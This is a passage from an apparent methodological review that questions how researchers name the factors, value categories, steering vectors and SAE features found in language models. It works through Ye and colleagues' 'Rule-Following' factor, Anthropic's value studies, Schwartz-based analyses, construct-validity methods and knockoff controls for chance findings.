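Ye and colleagues report that Rule-Following "enhances" safety. To see how much this finding depends on the factor's name, we can sort its 15 values by the name each best supports. The table leaves out "Serenity" (0.467) and "Ease" (0.452), which don't fit any of the three names well.

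| Possible name | Values that support it, with loadings | Average loading |
|---|---|---|
| Prudence | Realism 0.708, Prudence 0.676, Temperance 0.586 | 0.66 |
| Conscientiousness | Order 0.694, Responsibility 0.682, Efficiency 0.669, Timeliness 0.658, Reliability 0.598, Punctuality 0.594, Diligence 0.419 | 0.62 |
| Rule-Following | Law-Abiding Behavior 0.503, Legality 0.484, Rule-Following 0.445 | 0.48 |

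The published name has the weakest support. None of the six values that load most strongly mentions a rule, and "Rule-Following" ranks 14th of 15. The factor accounts for only about 20% of the variance in "Rule-Following" (loading 0.445), compared with 50% for "Realism".

The weight is 0.78 whichever name is used, but each name gives the safety result a different meaning. Under the name "Rule-Following", the result suggests that obedient models are safer, and a developer might respond by training a model to follow instructions more strictly. That could backfire if a company instructed the model to conceal a product defect. Under "Conscientiousness", the result suggests that models that value orderly, reliable work are safer. This would be more surprising, since a model could also help with a crime in an orderly, reliable way. Under "Prudence", the result is close to a truism, because we would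 expect a model that values foresight and restraint to be more careful with harmful requests.

Other results bear on the choice of name. Ye and colleagues also scored the subjects on Schwartz's ten values. If the factor were mainly about rules, it should correlate most with Conformity, which includes obeying rules, but it correlates at 0.42 with Conformity and 0.62 with Security. The separate value "Conformity" from the list of 123 loads on Risk-Taking instead, at −0.67. "Prudence" has a similar problem, because "Safety" also belongs to the low end of Risk-Taking. "Conscientiousness" is probably the best of the three names. Ye and colleagues' own description, "a grounded, pragmatic, and conscientious approach to life", also fits the factor better than the name they chose.

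A better test would use cases where the names lead to different predictions, like the wobbly ladder case for the six statements about green lights and tax returns. Researchers could ask models for advice on a workplace rule that puts customers at risk. Advice to follow the rule from models that score high on the factor would support "Rule-Following", whereas advice to break it would make "Prudence" more likely.

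The names of two other factors also affect how readers interpret the results. Self-Competence has the largest negative weight for safety, and its name could suggest that capable models are more dangerous. Its six values include "Recognition", "Achievement" and "Impact", so "Ambition" would fit at least as well and make the result less puzzling. Rationality correlates below 0.5 with all of Schwartz's values. Ye and colleagues see this as a difference between models and humans, and consider it consistent with models being more rational than people in many situations. But the factor measures support for objectivity, evidence, logic and neutrality, and a model can support all four and still reason badly.

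### Testing a name with blind ratings

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) shows a more direct way to test such names. The researchers gave 50 language models 45 questionnaires written for humans and found that one component explained 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. Statements about bodily sensations and feelings tended to go with high scores, so the researchers suspected that the component partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences, and they called it the "Pinocchio dimension".

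Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis then rated 300 items on six properties, including how much each item concerns a person's inner life and how socially desirable it is to agree with it. For 289 of these items, the researchers could test whether the ratings predicted the item's correlation with the component. With all six ratings in the model, inner life had a standardized coefficient of 0.23 and social desirability one of −0.41. This supported the proposed interpretation, but social desirability, which the nickname leaves out, was the stronger predictor. All six ratings together explained only 22.1% of the variance in the correlations.

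The same method would work for "Rule-Following". People who had not seen the loadings could rate all 123 value words separately on how much each involves obeying rules, doing careful work and avoiding danger. If the ratings for obeying rules predicted the loadings best, the name would have much stronger support. It would be important to include the 31 dropped values, because the researchers removed some of them for not fitting the factors.

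### How well the five factors fit and predict

Ye and colleagues compared their system with two versions of Schwartz's, one with four broad values and one with ten narrower ones. The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than assuming the values are uncorrelated. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, so lower is better. Safety accuracy is how often a simple classifier, using the value scores of two language models, picks the safer one.

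| Value system | CFI | RMSEA | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, five factors | 0.68 | 0.12 | 87% ± 9 |
| Schwartz, four values | 0.56 | 0.10 | 81% ± 15 |
| Schwartz, ten values | 0.23 | 0.11 | 74% ± 16 |

Psychologists usually want a CFI of at least 0.90 and an RMSEA of no more than 0.08, so none of the three systems fits well. The new system has the best CFI and does better on two measures that penalize complexity, but its RMSEA is the worst.

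The comparison also favours the new system. Ye and colleagues chose which values to keep partly by how clearly they loaded on its five factors. They then used an embedding model to assign the values they kept to Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning. Schwartz's theory was therefore tested on words selected partly because they fit the new system. A fairer comparison would use all 123 values, or Schwartz's own items.

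The reliability figures are also less impressive than they look. An α of 0.84 across 15 values requires an average correlation of only about 0.26 between them, and the researchers had removed values partly to raise α.

The 693 subjects are also far from independent. Each model appears 21 times, and several models belong to the same family, including seven versions of Qwen1.5. Ye and colleagues built the system on half of the data and tested its fit on the other half. Unless they kept all 21 subjects from each model together, most models would appear in both halves. They also resampled the data to have at least five data points per value, but this repeats existing subjects without adding information.

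Ye and colleagues measured 17 models with two very different sets of prompts, one designed to reveal values and the other to provoke harmful answers. Within each model, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.87 on average, which they cite as evidence that the results are stable. This is encouraging given how much the prompts differ, but each correlation covers only five factors, and the scores could match because nearly all assistants score high on Social Responsibility and low on Risk-Taking. Comparing one model's scores with another's would show how much of the 0.87 is specific to the model.

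Ye and colleagues also report that models with more consistent values tend to be safer, with a correlation of 0.73. In their published figures, the correlation depends on three models, Mistral 7B v0.1, Vicuna 7B and Qwen1.5 1.8B, which score lowest on both consistency and safety. Among the other 14 models, it is about −0.03.

The safety predictions are the strongest result, since 87% accuracy is clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The advantage over Schwartz's four values is less certain, because accuracy varied widely between random splits of a small set of models. In an earlier study by Ye and colleagues, which used the same procedure with 17 models, Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions predicted safety better than Schwartz's values did. The best accuracy with any of the four existing theories in that study was 85.6%, only 1.4 percentage points below the new system's.

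The new system also did slightly better than Schwartz's ten values when the researchers used it to train a model towards human preferences. It scored −1.26 for harmlessness, compared with −1.40 for Schwartz's values (higher is better), and almost the same for helpfulness. But switching to ValueLlama and changing some training details had already raised the harmlessness score for Schwartz's values from −1.52 to −1.40, so the choice of value system mattered about as much as these technical changes. The preferred values that the researchers extracted from human judgments also included the maximum level of Self-Competence, the factor with the largest negative weight for safety. People therefore do not always prefer answers with the traits that make a model safer on the benchmark.

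Numbering the factors instead of naming them would not change the accuracy of the safety predictions, as long as researchers calculate the scores from the underlying values. But ValueLlama can also score text for any value directly from its name. Someone who wanted a quick measure of the third factor could give ValueLlama the phrase "Rule-Following" in place of the 15 values. The name would then change the scores as well as their interpretation, and the result would mostly reflect one of the factor's weakest values.

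## Values read from conversations and through human value theories

ValueLex and the five-factor system of Ye and colleagues both depend on questions that researchers wrote to bring out a model's values. Researchers can also name the values they find in a model's ordinary conversations with people, or start from a psychological theory of human values, which supplies the names before anyone collects data.

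### From conversations to five categories

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values Anthropic's Claude expresses to its users. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku filtered out those that were mostly about facts, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each remaining conversation and listed the values the assistant expressed, each in one to four words. It found about four per conversation and 3,307 different values in total.

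The researchers defined a value broadly, as any normative consideration that seems to influence a reply. In one of their examples, a user wants shorter titles for products such as plastic chillies, and the assistant supplies them. The values listed for this conversation were "helpfulness", "efficiency", "clarity" and "practical competence". When the researchers asked only for values that the assistant had explicitly stated, the answer was "none".

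Huang and colleagues also instructed Claude to look for places where the assistant endorses the user's values and helps the user achieve them. "Helpfulness" was the most common label, appearing in 23.4% of conversations. The researchers considered leaving out such baseline values, but kept them because they make up so much of what the assistant expresses.

The researchers first grouped the 3,307 values that had similar meanings. Claude 3.5 Haiku then proposed broader categories, assigned each value to one of them, and named the categories after their contents. Repeating this produced 266 categories, then 26, then five: Practical, Epistemic, Social, Protective and Personal. The researchers had chosen the number five in advance. Afterwards they reviewed every category and rewrote any name or description that seemed unclear or inaccurate, so the published names come from both Haiku and the researchers.

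Six reviewers checked the extracted values on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and found that they matched human judgment 98.8% of the time. The reviewers only judged whether Claude's list was good, so several different lists could have passed. Huang and colleagues did not test whether two reviewers would agree. The check also did not cover the five categories, and Anthropic's summary of the study, *Values in the wild*, acknowledges that some values may be in the wrong category.

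### Moving one word

Moving a single value to another category can change the main results. "Transparency" appeared in 17.4% of conversations and, with four values per conversation on average, makes up about 4.4% of all the values expressed. It could reasonably go in several categories, since being open about evidence helps people know things, while being open about risks helps protect them. If an editor moved it from the epistemic to the protective values, the epistemic share would fall by about 4.4 percentage points and the protective share would rise by the same amount.

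| Category | Published share of values expressed | Share after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | 17.8% |
| Social | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Protective | 13.9% | 18.3% |
| Personal | 11.1% | 11.1% |

Epistemic values would drop from second place to fourth. Huang and colleagues report that practical and epistemic values together make up more than half of the total, but after the move their share would be 49.2%. If "transparency" had instead started among the protective values and moved to the epistemic ones, the protective share would fall to 9.5%, the lowest of the five. A reader might then conclude that Claude cares relatively little about safety, even though the conversations would be the same.

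### Values that include their topic

Results about individual values don't depend on the five categories. Huang and colleagues tested which values come up unusually often in which tasks, and found "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial historical events and "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice. They concluded that many of Claude's values depend strongly on context.

Some of this dependence may come from the wording of the labels. If the assistant corrects a mistake, a labeller will probably write "historical accuracy" when the conversation is about a war and "technical precision" when it is about an engine. The researchers also found "patient autonomy" in healthcare, "team autonomy" at work and "learner autonomy" in education. They see these as forms that a value takes in different settings, but the three labels could also be names for the same value, which would be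 a case of the jangle fallacy. "Healthy boundaries" is better evidence of context dependence because the phrase could apply to many topics. Researchers could merge labels that differ only in topic and see how many of the associations remain.

### Four pairs of opposed values

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* summarized the same values with four axes. The researchers sorted the 3,307 values by hand into 339 broader ones. They sampled 309,815 new conversations, divided about equally across three Claude models and 20 languages, and had Claude mark whether each of the 339 values was present in each conversation. They then adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, and looked for the main directions along which the marks varied together.

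| Axis | Values that define the first end | Values that define the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | accommodation, adaptability, respect for preferences | responsible communication, responsibility, harm reduction |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | positive framing, warmth, encouragement | rigor, accuracy, transparency |
| Depth vs. Brevity | nuance, depth and substance, critical thinking | brevity, respect for preferences, compliance |
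| Candor vs. Execution | intellectual honesty, honesty, intellectual humility | results orientation, optimization, action orientation |

The Decoder reports that the four axes capture 15% of the variation that remained after these adjustments. If the 339 values were unrelated and varied equally, four axes would capture only about 1.2%, so the values do form patterns. But most of the differences between conversations lie outside the four axes.

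Warmth and rigor are opposed only in the sense that they appear together less often than chance would predict. Suppose 400 of 1,000 conversations express warmth and 300 express rigor. If the two were unrelated, about 120 conversations would express both. If only 90 do, the correlation is negative (about −0.13), and an analysis could place the two values at opposite ends of an axis even though 90 conversations contain both. Anthropic also notes that Claude can be warm and rigorous in the same conversation. The negative correlation could also come partly from the labelling, if Claude is less likely to label a reply as rigorous after labelling it as encouraging.

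A position on the axis reflects the balance between its two ends, so a conversation with plenty of warmth and rigor can score the same as one with neither. A model can also move towards "Rigor" just by becoming less warm. Reporting how often each model expresses the values at each end would distinguish these cases.

Other names would also fit some of the ends. "Compliance", "accommodation" and "respect for preferences" are among the strongest values at the "Brevity" end, which Anthropic describes as doing only what the user asked. Claude leans furthest towards this end in Arabic. Readers might conclude from the published name that Arabic speakers get shorter answers, but if the end were called "Compliance", they might conclude that Arabic speakers get a more obedient assistant. "Candor", like "Masculinity", the old name of one of Hofstede's dimensions, adds an association that the data may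 not support. Anthropic says the axis contrasts openness about uncertainty with a more polished and confident answer. Calling the first end "Candor" makes the second sound less honest, even though a confident answer can be honest if the model has good grounds for it.

### Checking the axes against impressions

The three models differ only slightly on these axes. On average, Sonnet 4.6 is 0.14 standard deviations towards Deference and Opus 4.7 is 0.24 towards Caution. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time.

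Anthropic compared the results with what people already thought of the models. Users had commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, staff had described it as relatively transparent, honest and humble, and the company's launch post had called Sonnet 4.6 warm. The results agreed with these impressions, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that its method tracks something real about the models' behaviour.

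This is reasonable evidence that the models differ, but weaker evidence for the names. Users who complain about hedging and researchers who report caution or candor may be describing the same replies. The agreement is also doubtful for one axis. Sonnet 4.6 averages 0.17 standard deviations towards Warmth and Opus 4.6 averages 0.10 towards Rigor. If the samples are equal in size, the three averages must add up to zero, which puts Opus 4.7 at about 0.07 towards Rigor. Yet Anthropic says Opus 4.7 leans furthest towards Rigor and is known for it.

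Differences between languages were largest on Warmth vs. Rigor and Candor vs. Execution. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Anthropic suggests that someone who asks for feedback on a business plan in Hindi might get a different impression of its quality from someone who asks in Russian. But the behaviour behind the "warmth" label includes polite language, so a labeller that works with English value words may count ordinary courtesy in another language as warmth. Anthropic acknowledges that conversational norms differ between languages. Researchers could test this by having the same labeller mark replies written by human advisers in Hindi and Russian. If the human replies differed by as much, the differences would reflect the languages more than Claude.

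### Schwartz's ten values

Researchers apply Schwartz's 1992 theory to language models more often than any other theory of human values. It identifies ten basic values, each defined by a goal that motivates people. The descriptions below condense the definitions that Wu and Piper gave to language models in *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026).

| Value | Goal | Broader group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
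| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social norms | Conservation |
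| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one knows | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, roughly in the order of the table, with Universalism next to Self-direction. Neighbouring values have compatible goals, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. So a person who cares a lot about Benevolence will usually care about Universalism too, but less about Power. This is a stronger kind of opposition than the one between warmth and rigor, because the theory explains why the goals conflict and predicts which values should be far apart.

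### A circle built from ten vectors

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for Schwartz's circle of values inside Qwen2.5 7B. They selected 26,334 real user questions relevant to these values and had the model answer them. For each value, GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into those that expressed it and those that did not, and the researchers built a steering vector from the two groups. They did this once without instructions and once with instructions to prioritize the value. They then calculated the main direction shared by each value's two vectors.

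When the researchers mapped the ten shared directions, two principal components accounted for 72.5% of the variance, and values from the same broader group lay close together. They then rotated and scaled the map to match Schwartz's circle as closely as possible. The fit had an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7 for the four broader groups and was significantly better than chance for the ten individual values.

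The 72.5% is well above the 22% or so that two components would account for if the ten directions were equally long and unrelated, since ten directions vary along at most nine dimensions once their average is subtracted. But a high percentage shows only that the directions lie close to a plane. The evidence for a circle comes from the positions of the values on the map.

Some of the structure follows from how Han and colleagues built the vectors. They made one for each of Schwartz's ten values, so the analysis could not find an eleventh. The labelling could also produce some of the similarities between vectors, as with ValueLlama's scores. If GPT-4o-mini often counts the same answer, such as advice to volunteer at a homeless shelter, as both Benevolence and Universalism, the two vectors will be similar regardless of how the model itself represents those values. Opposition on the map is also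 relative to the average vector, so two vectors that point in fairly similar directions can appear on opposite sides if they differ from that average in opposite ways.

The researchers ran the same analysis on the differences between the vectors made with and without instructions, and the circle did not appear. The method therefore does not arrange every set of ten vectors into Schwartz's circle. However, these differences mostly reflected how readily the model follows instructions, so they contained little information about values for the method to arrange. A more direct control would ignore the activations and calculate how often GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer two different value labels. If those overlaps alone reproduced the circle, the circle found in the activations could come from the labeller.

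A test of behaviour gives better support for the vectors' names. On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark based on text adventure games, steering with the Power vector increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and steering with the Benevolence vector reduced both. These results could have contradicted the names, and Han and colleagues had not used the games to build the vectors.

### Morals that fit none of the ten values

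A theory of human values can fit text written by a model better than text written by people. Wu and Piper translated plot summaries of 14 novels from different countries into 14 languages each and asked three people per version to write the moral of the story, which gave 588 human morals. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote another 392. Wu and Piper then used each model to label every moral with whichever of Schwartz's ten values it expressed, if any.

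| Model that judged the morals | Human morals with none of the ten values | Model-written morals with none of the ten values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 0.1% |

People wrote morals such as "Fate takes strange paths" and "Sometimes not knowing is a remedy", which don't obviously express any of the ten values. The models wrote more often about principles. For one story, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals contained the word "justice". The definition of Universalism given to the judging models also contains that word, so a judging model could match these morals to Universalism by the word alone.

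Both judges found that human morals fit the theory less often, but they disagreed widely about how many failed to fit, so the 35.9% partly reflects how strictly GPT-4o applies the definitions. The researchers had also replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked too much like a model's. This could have exaggerated the difference, but not by enough to explain it. Even if every discarded moral had expressed one of the ten values, GPT-4o's figure would still have been about 32%.

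By GPT-4o's judgments, a study that compared only the values it could classify would leave out more than a third of the human morals but almost none of the models'. It might then report that people and models differ somewhat in how often they mention Security or Power, and miss that people often drew lessons outside the theory.

### Comparability and coverage

The main argument for borrowing a human theory is that researchers can then compare models with people. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 35 people and 12 language models rank the same 140 statements based on Schwartz's theory. Each had to place exactly eight statements in the highest of nine levels, 12 in the next, and so on, so none of them could rate everything as important. If people and models had written their own lists of values, researchers could not have told whether differences between the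 lists reflected different values or different vocabulary.

Even with a fixed set of statements, researchers have to name the factors they find. The people's rankings formed three factors, which Zheng and colleagues named "Empathic Protection", "Civic Decency" and "Liberty & Accountability" after an expert review. Only five people defined the third factor.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, made a much larger comparison, using Schwartz's ten values to place 106 models and about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents in one space. Most models were further from the closest country than any two countries were from each other. Measuring this distance required a shared set of values. But the people filled in a survey, while each model answered 150,000 queries across 625 scenarios. Some of the distance may therefore come from the difference in questions, and treating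 the two "Power" scores as the same measure risks the jingle fallacy.

The researchers also sorted the survey respondents into five types. They called one "The Quiet Conformist", although its main characteristic was low scores on all ten values, including Conformity. "Low scorers" would describe this group more accurately and leave open whether its members hold weak values or just avoid strong answers.

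The argument for labels drawn from conversations is that they cover values a human theory leaves out. Huang and colleagues found an equivalent for each of Schwartz's values in their own list, but they note that few human theories include anything like "logical coherence" or "strategic thinking". They also doubt that we can learn much about a model's behaviour from its score for something like hedonism. If more than half of the values Claude expresses are practical or epistemic, a study limited to Schwartz's ten values would miss much of what guides its answers.

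Whether Schwartz missed these values depends on what counts as a value. In his theory, a value is a broad goal that applies across situations. "Clarity" could be such a goal, but it could also just be a quality of good writing, which a theory of values need not include. Huang and colleagues' definition includes anything that seems to influence a reply, so it was bound to produce a longer list.

Labels drawn from conversations also cover less when researchers reuse them on newer models. In the 2026 study, Claude could mark only the 339 values that Anthropic had derived from the earlier list, which came from conversations with Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Using a fixed set let Anthropic compare the newer models with each other, but a value that first appeared in Opus 4.7 would have had no label. Anthropic could measure this loss by having Claude list the values in a sample of the new conversations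 without a preset list, then counting how many fit none of the 339.

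## Validation and naming practices that help

Different checks catch different naming mistakes. Inserting a few words into unrelated text, or paraphrasing them away, reveals features that respond to the words rather than the idea. Steering at several strengths reveals effects that change with strength, and the competing-target test reveals vectors that a rival name would fit about as well. All of these checks have exposed wrong names in real models. Label scores are weaker evidence because features of random networks can also score well.

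Other practices deal with mistakes that these checks miss. Some are backed by decades of results in psychology, while others are so far only proposals.

### Names that make no predictions

A name is hard to refute if nobody has said what would follow from it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, addressed this by treating a test's name as a claim about a construct, an attribute that people are supposed to have and the test is supposed to reflect. They held that defining a construct means stating the laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. They called these laws a nomological network.

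In Cronbach and Meehl's main example, scores on an invented test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no interpretation until someone says that the test measures "anxiety proneness". It might instead measure "academic aspiration", in which case a threat to the students' money should have a different effect from a failed exam. In further imaginary findings, the test correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The last result is especially useful because it counts against "academic aspiration", while a general list of successes might have fitted both names.

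They also show how new evidence can prove a name wrong. A researcher finds that four tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities share a large factor, and interprets it as "manipulation of words". This seems right when low scorers misread complicated directions. But then a block-arranging test with mimed instructions loads strongly on the same factor. This result contradicts the name because, unlike a list of the four tests, the name implies which new tests will behave like the old ones.

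Psychologists built the "Psychopathic Deviate" scale by comparing hospital patients with other people. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and nurses whose supervisors described them as "not shy" all scored high on it. Cronbach and Meehl report that clinicians familiar with the scale could have guessed these results, but doubt that anyone could write a short description covering both the hunters and the actors. Clinicians learned more from the scale's network of associations than from its name, and someone who knew only the name would probably not have thought of actors.

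*Case Study*, an assessment of SAE features on the Mechanistic Validity website, sketches a network of predictions for labels such as "deception". If the label is right, the feature should fire on deceptive text, steering with it should produce deception, and an SAE trained with another seed should have a similar feature. The feature should also not fire on sarcasm, fiction or hypothetical cases, but researchers rarely test this. *Case Study* calls the first prediction circular because the label came from the texts on which the feature fired. This is true for those texts, but new ones can still refute the label, as they did for some of the features Tian and colleagues tested.

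The method only works if people agree on the network. If one psychologist takes "aggressiveness" to mean assault and another also includes hostility that people never act on, the same results can confirm the name for one and refute it for the other. Researchers admire the method, but Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few use networks to quantify validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

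### Names that fit a neighbour equally well

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Campbell and Fiske argued that every score reflects both a trait and a method of measuring it. Two scores can agree because of either, so researchers need at least two traits and two methods to tell which. According to Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske's matrix was partly an attempt to supply a set procedure, which Cronbach and Meehl had not given researchers.

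Suppose an SAE has features labelled "deception" and "fiction", two concepts that are easy to confuse because both involve untrue statements. Researchers take four measurements on each of 500 texts. Two come from probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from a model's activations. The researchers train one probe on people's judgments of which texts are deceptive and the other on judgments of which are fictional, using texts outside the 500. The other two come from steering, where the researchers turn each feature down and record how much the model's continuation of the text changes. If the names are right, turning down "deception" should change the continuation most for texts that the deception probe rates as deceptive.

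The table gives two sets of invented correlations across the 500 texts.

| Pair of measurements | Names supported | Names refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Deception probe, turning down "deception" | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Fiction probe, turning down "fiction" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Deception probe, turning down "fiction" | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Fiction probe, turning down "deception" | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| The two probes | 0.30 | 0.60 |
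| Turning down "deception", turning down "fiction" | 0.25 | 0.55 |

A team that reported only the first two rows would have the same evidence in both cases, and 0.45 looks respectable. But in the right-hand column, turning down the "deception" feature matters more for fictional texts (0.60) than for deceptive ones (0.45). These results don't support the feature's name, and "fiction" would fit better. They do support the other feature's name, though only narrowly (0.50 against 0.40).

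Campbell and Fiske also wanted measures of the same trait to agree more than measures of different traits that share a method. In the right-hand column, the probes fail this test too, with a correlation of 0.60, possibly because both respond to dialogue. But most of the psychological measures that Campbell and Fiske examined also failed it, so this result alone would be a weak reason to reject a name.

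One of their real examples has the same two-by-two layout. Researchers had objective measures and peer ratings of both intelligence and effort for 166 people. The objective measure of effort correlated 0.40 with peer ratings of effort, which seems to support its name, but 0.46 with peer ratings of intelligence.

The matrix gave even less support to a 1930s test of "social intelligence". Three of its subtests, on remembering faces, sense of humour and recognizing mental states, correlated with each other at only 0.28 on average, but at 0.33 with different kinds of subtests from a test of general mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data completely failed to establish social intelligence as a separate dimension.

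They then rearranged the same correlations, treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits, and social and abstract content as the two methods. Comprehension and vocabulary now showed some validity, but memory did not. Researchers can use the matrix to reject a name, but they have to think of a better one themselves.

There is good evidence that Campbell and Fiske's test doesn't reject every trait. In a study of 124 trainee clinical psychologists, the trainees, their teammates and the staff rated each trainee on 22 traits. For 13 of the traits, including assertiveness, ratings of the same trait agreed clearly more than ratings of different traits did, for every pair of sources. For "Unshakable Poise", the correlation between trainees' and teammates' ratings was only 0.14.

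For SAE features, the evidence is mostly missing. *Case Study* draws up a matrix that compares a probe, an analysis of the model's weights, and two SAEs with different seeds, but it could fill in only the comparison between the two SAEs. The competing-target test supplies part of such a matrix because it compares two names, but its only method is steering.

### Networks for benchmarks

Benchmark names raise the same problem, since a high score on a "reasoning" test can lead readers to expect from the model whatever they would expect from a person who reasons well. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, proposes that researchers specify a nomological network, meaning how the capability should relate to other capabilities and to observable behavior, before they write any test questions.

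The proposal has four steps. Researchers first state which tasks belong to reasoning and how reasoning should relate to other abilities. Freiesleben takes these relations from a theory of human abilities, in which reasoning is related to working memory but not to emotional intelligence. Researchers then build a test for each task and check that its questions represent the task, that it agrees with other tests of the same task, and that it predicts performance in practice. Next, they combine the tasks into a reasoning score and check whether its correlations across models match the relations they stated at the start. If they don't match, the researchers have to revise either the tests or the stated relations, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first.

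This approach has an advantage over Borsboom's because it doesn't require reasoning to exist as a single thing inside the model. However, a theory of human abilities may not apply to language models. Freiesleben accepts that the network may need to change, but wants to start from the human version because readers will interpret "reasoning" in its human sense.

The third step could also go wrong because larger models tend to do better on most tests, so reasoning and emotional intelligence would probably correlate across models even if they had little to do with each other. Comparing models of similar size and training would help. Freiesleben's argument is conceptual and the procedure has not been applied to real scores, so we don't yet know whether it would catch a wrongly named benchmark.

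### How often researchers check

*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers validate the measures they compute from text for social concepts such as political bias. It codes the evidence reported in 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025. The table shows four of its seven criteria.

| Evidence reported | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score is stable | 11 | 4 | 2 |
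| It agrees with an independent measure of the same concept | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| It is distinct from topic, style and similar influences | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| It predicts an outside result | 1 | 3 | 13 |

Stability was the criterion that the papers met most often, but it is the least relevant to whether a name is right. A score that measured text length would be perfectly stable under any name. Li and colleagues selected the papers themselves and report no check of whether a second person would have coded them the same way, so the exact counts are uncertain. Still, they found that none of the 17 papers fully met the criterion most likely to expose a wrong name.

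They warn that two papers could both report a measure of "bias" while tracking different mixtures of bias, topic and style. They call this the jangle fallacy, but by the usual definitions it is the jingle fallacy, since the two measures share a name.

Li and colleagues demonstrated their checks on a score for gratitude in online comments. Small changes to the method barely affected the score, but the comments' vocabulary, which they treated as a measure of topic, accounted for 78% of its variance. They take this as a sign that the score depends heavily on something other than gratitude. But "thanks" is part of the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring comments included "Thank you!", so removing the influence of vocabulary also removes much of what makes a comment grateful. Clearer evidence of a problem is a comment that the score rated highly because it contained "thank you", although the writer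 was insulting someone as ungrateful. "Uses words of thanks" would be a safer name than "gratitude".

Li and colleagues also propose a check that might handle this better. A language model rewrites each text to remove the concept while keeping the topic, and researchers subtract the rewritten version's score from the original's. "Thanks for the lift home" might become "You gave me a lift home", so the difference would come mostly from the thanks. They did not try this check in their demonstration, and it would need separate tests to show that the rewriting changes nothing else.

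The second audit concerns claims about causes. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that a good result on a validation test does not by itself establish a causal explanation. For example, steering with a feature may change a model's behaviour, but this doesn't show that the feature is a basic unit of the model. A dictionary of a different size might split it into several features, each needing its own name.

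Lin and Liu examined ten prominent interpretability papers. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed some of them. Only two clearly separated those assumptions from validation results, and both were about how interpretability methods fail. An extension to 30 papers also found no such section, but this result means little because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which would be unlikely to mention one. The coders also agreed poorly on how much a paper had disclosed (Cohen's κ of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

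Lin and Liu ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and how they support it, list the assumptions in the main text, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions were false. They borrow the practice from economics, where it gave critics something specific to challenge, though it didn't end disputes. For a feature called "deception", one assumption would be that the same effect could not come from a feature for fiction or role-play. Stating that assumption would at least prompt a reviewer to ask for a comparison with such a feature. Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections on assumptions could become a formality, and nobody has shown that they lead to better names.

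Barez and colleagues also point out that interpretability researchers often choose favourable examples and leave out simple baselines, such as random activations. Researchers should use a baseline to check whether a method found anything unusual before arguing about what to call it.

### Patterns that arise by chance

Among thousands of features, some will seem related to almost anything. If a researcher tested 512 irrelevant features at the usual 5% significance level, about 26 would pass by chance, and the researcher could then give each one a plausible name. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls for this with a statistical method called knockoffs.

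A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same pattern of correlations with the other features, but the researcher creates it without looking at the outcome of interest, so it adds no information about the outcome. The researcher then fits one model to predict the outcome from all the features and all their knockoffs. For each feature j, the difference in importance is

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

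where βⱼ is the weight of the feature and β̃ⱼ the weight of its knockoff. If a feature is irrelevant, the model has no reason to prefer it to its copy, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore indicates how many of the large positive ones are probably due to luck. To keep the expected share of false discoveries at or below q, the researcher selects features above the smallest threshold t for which

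(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

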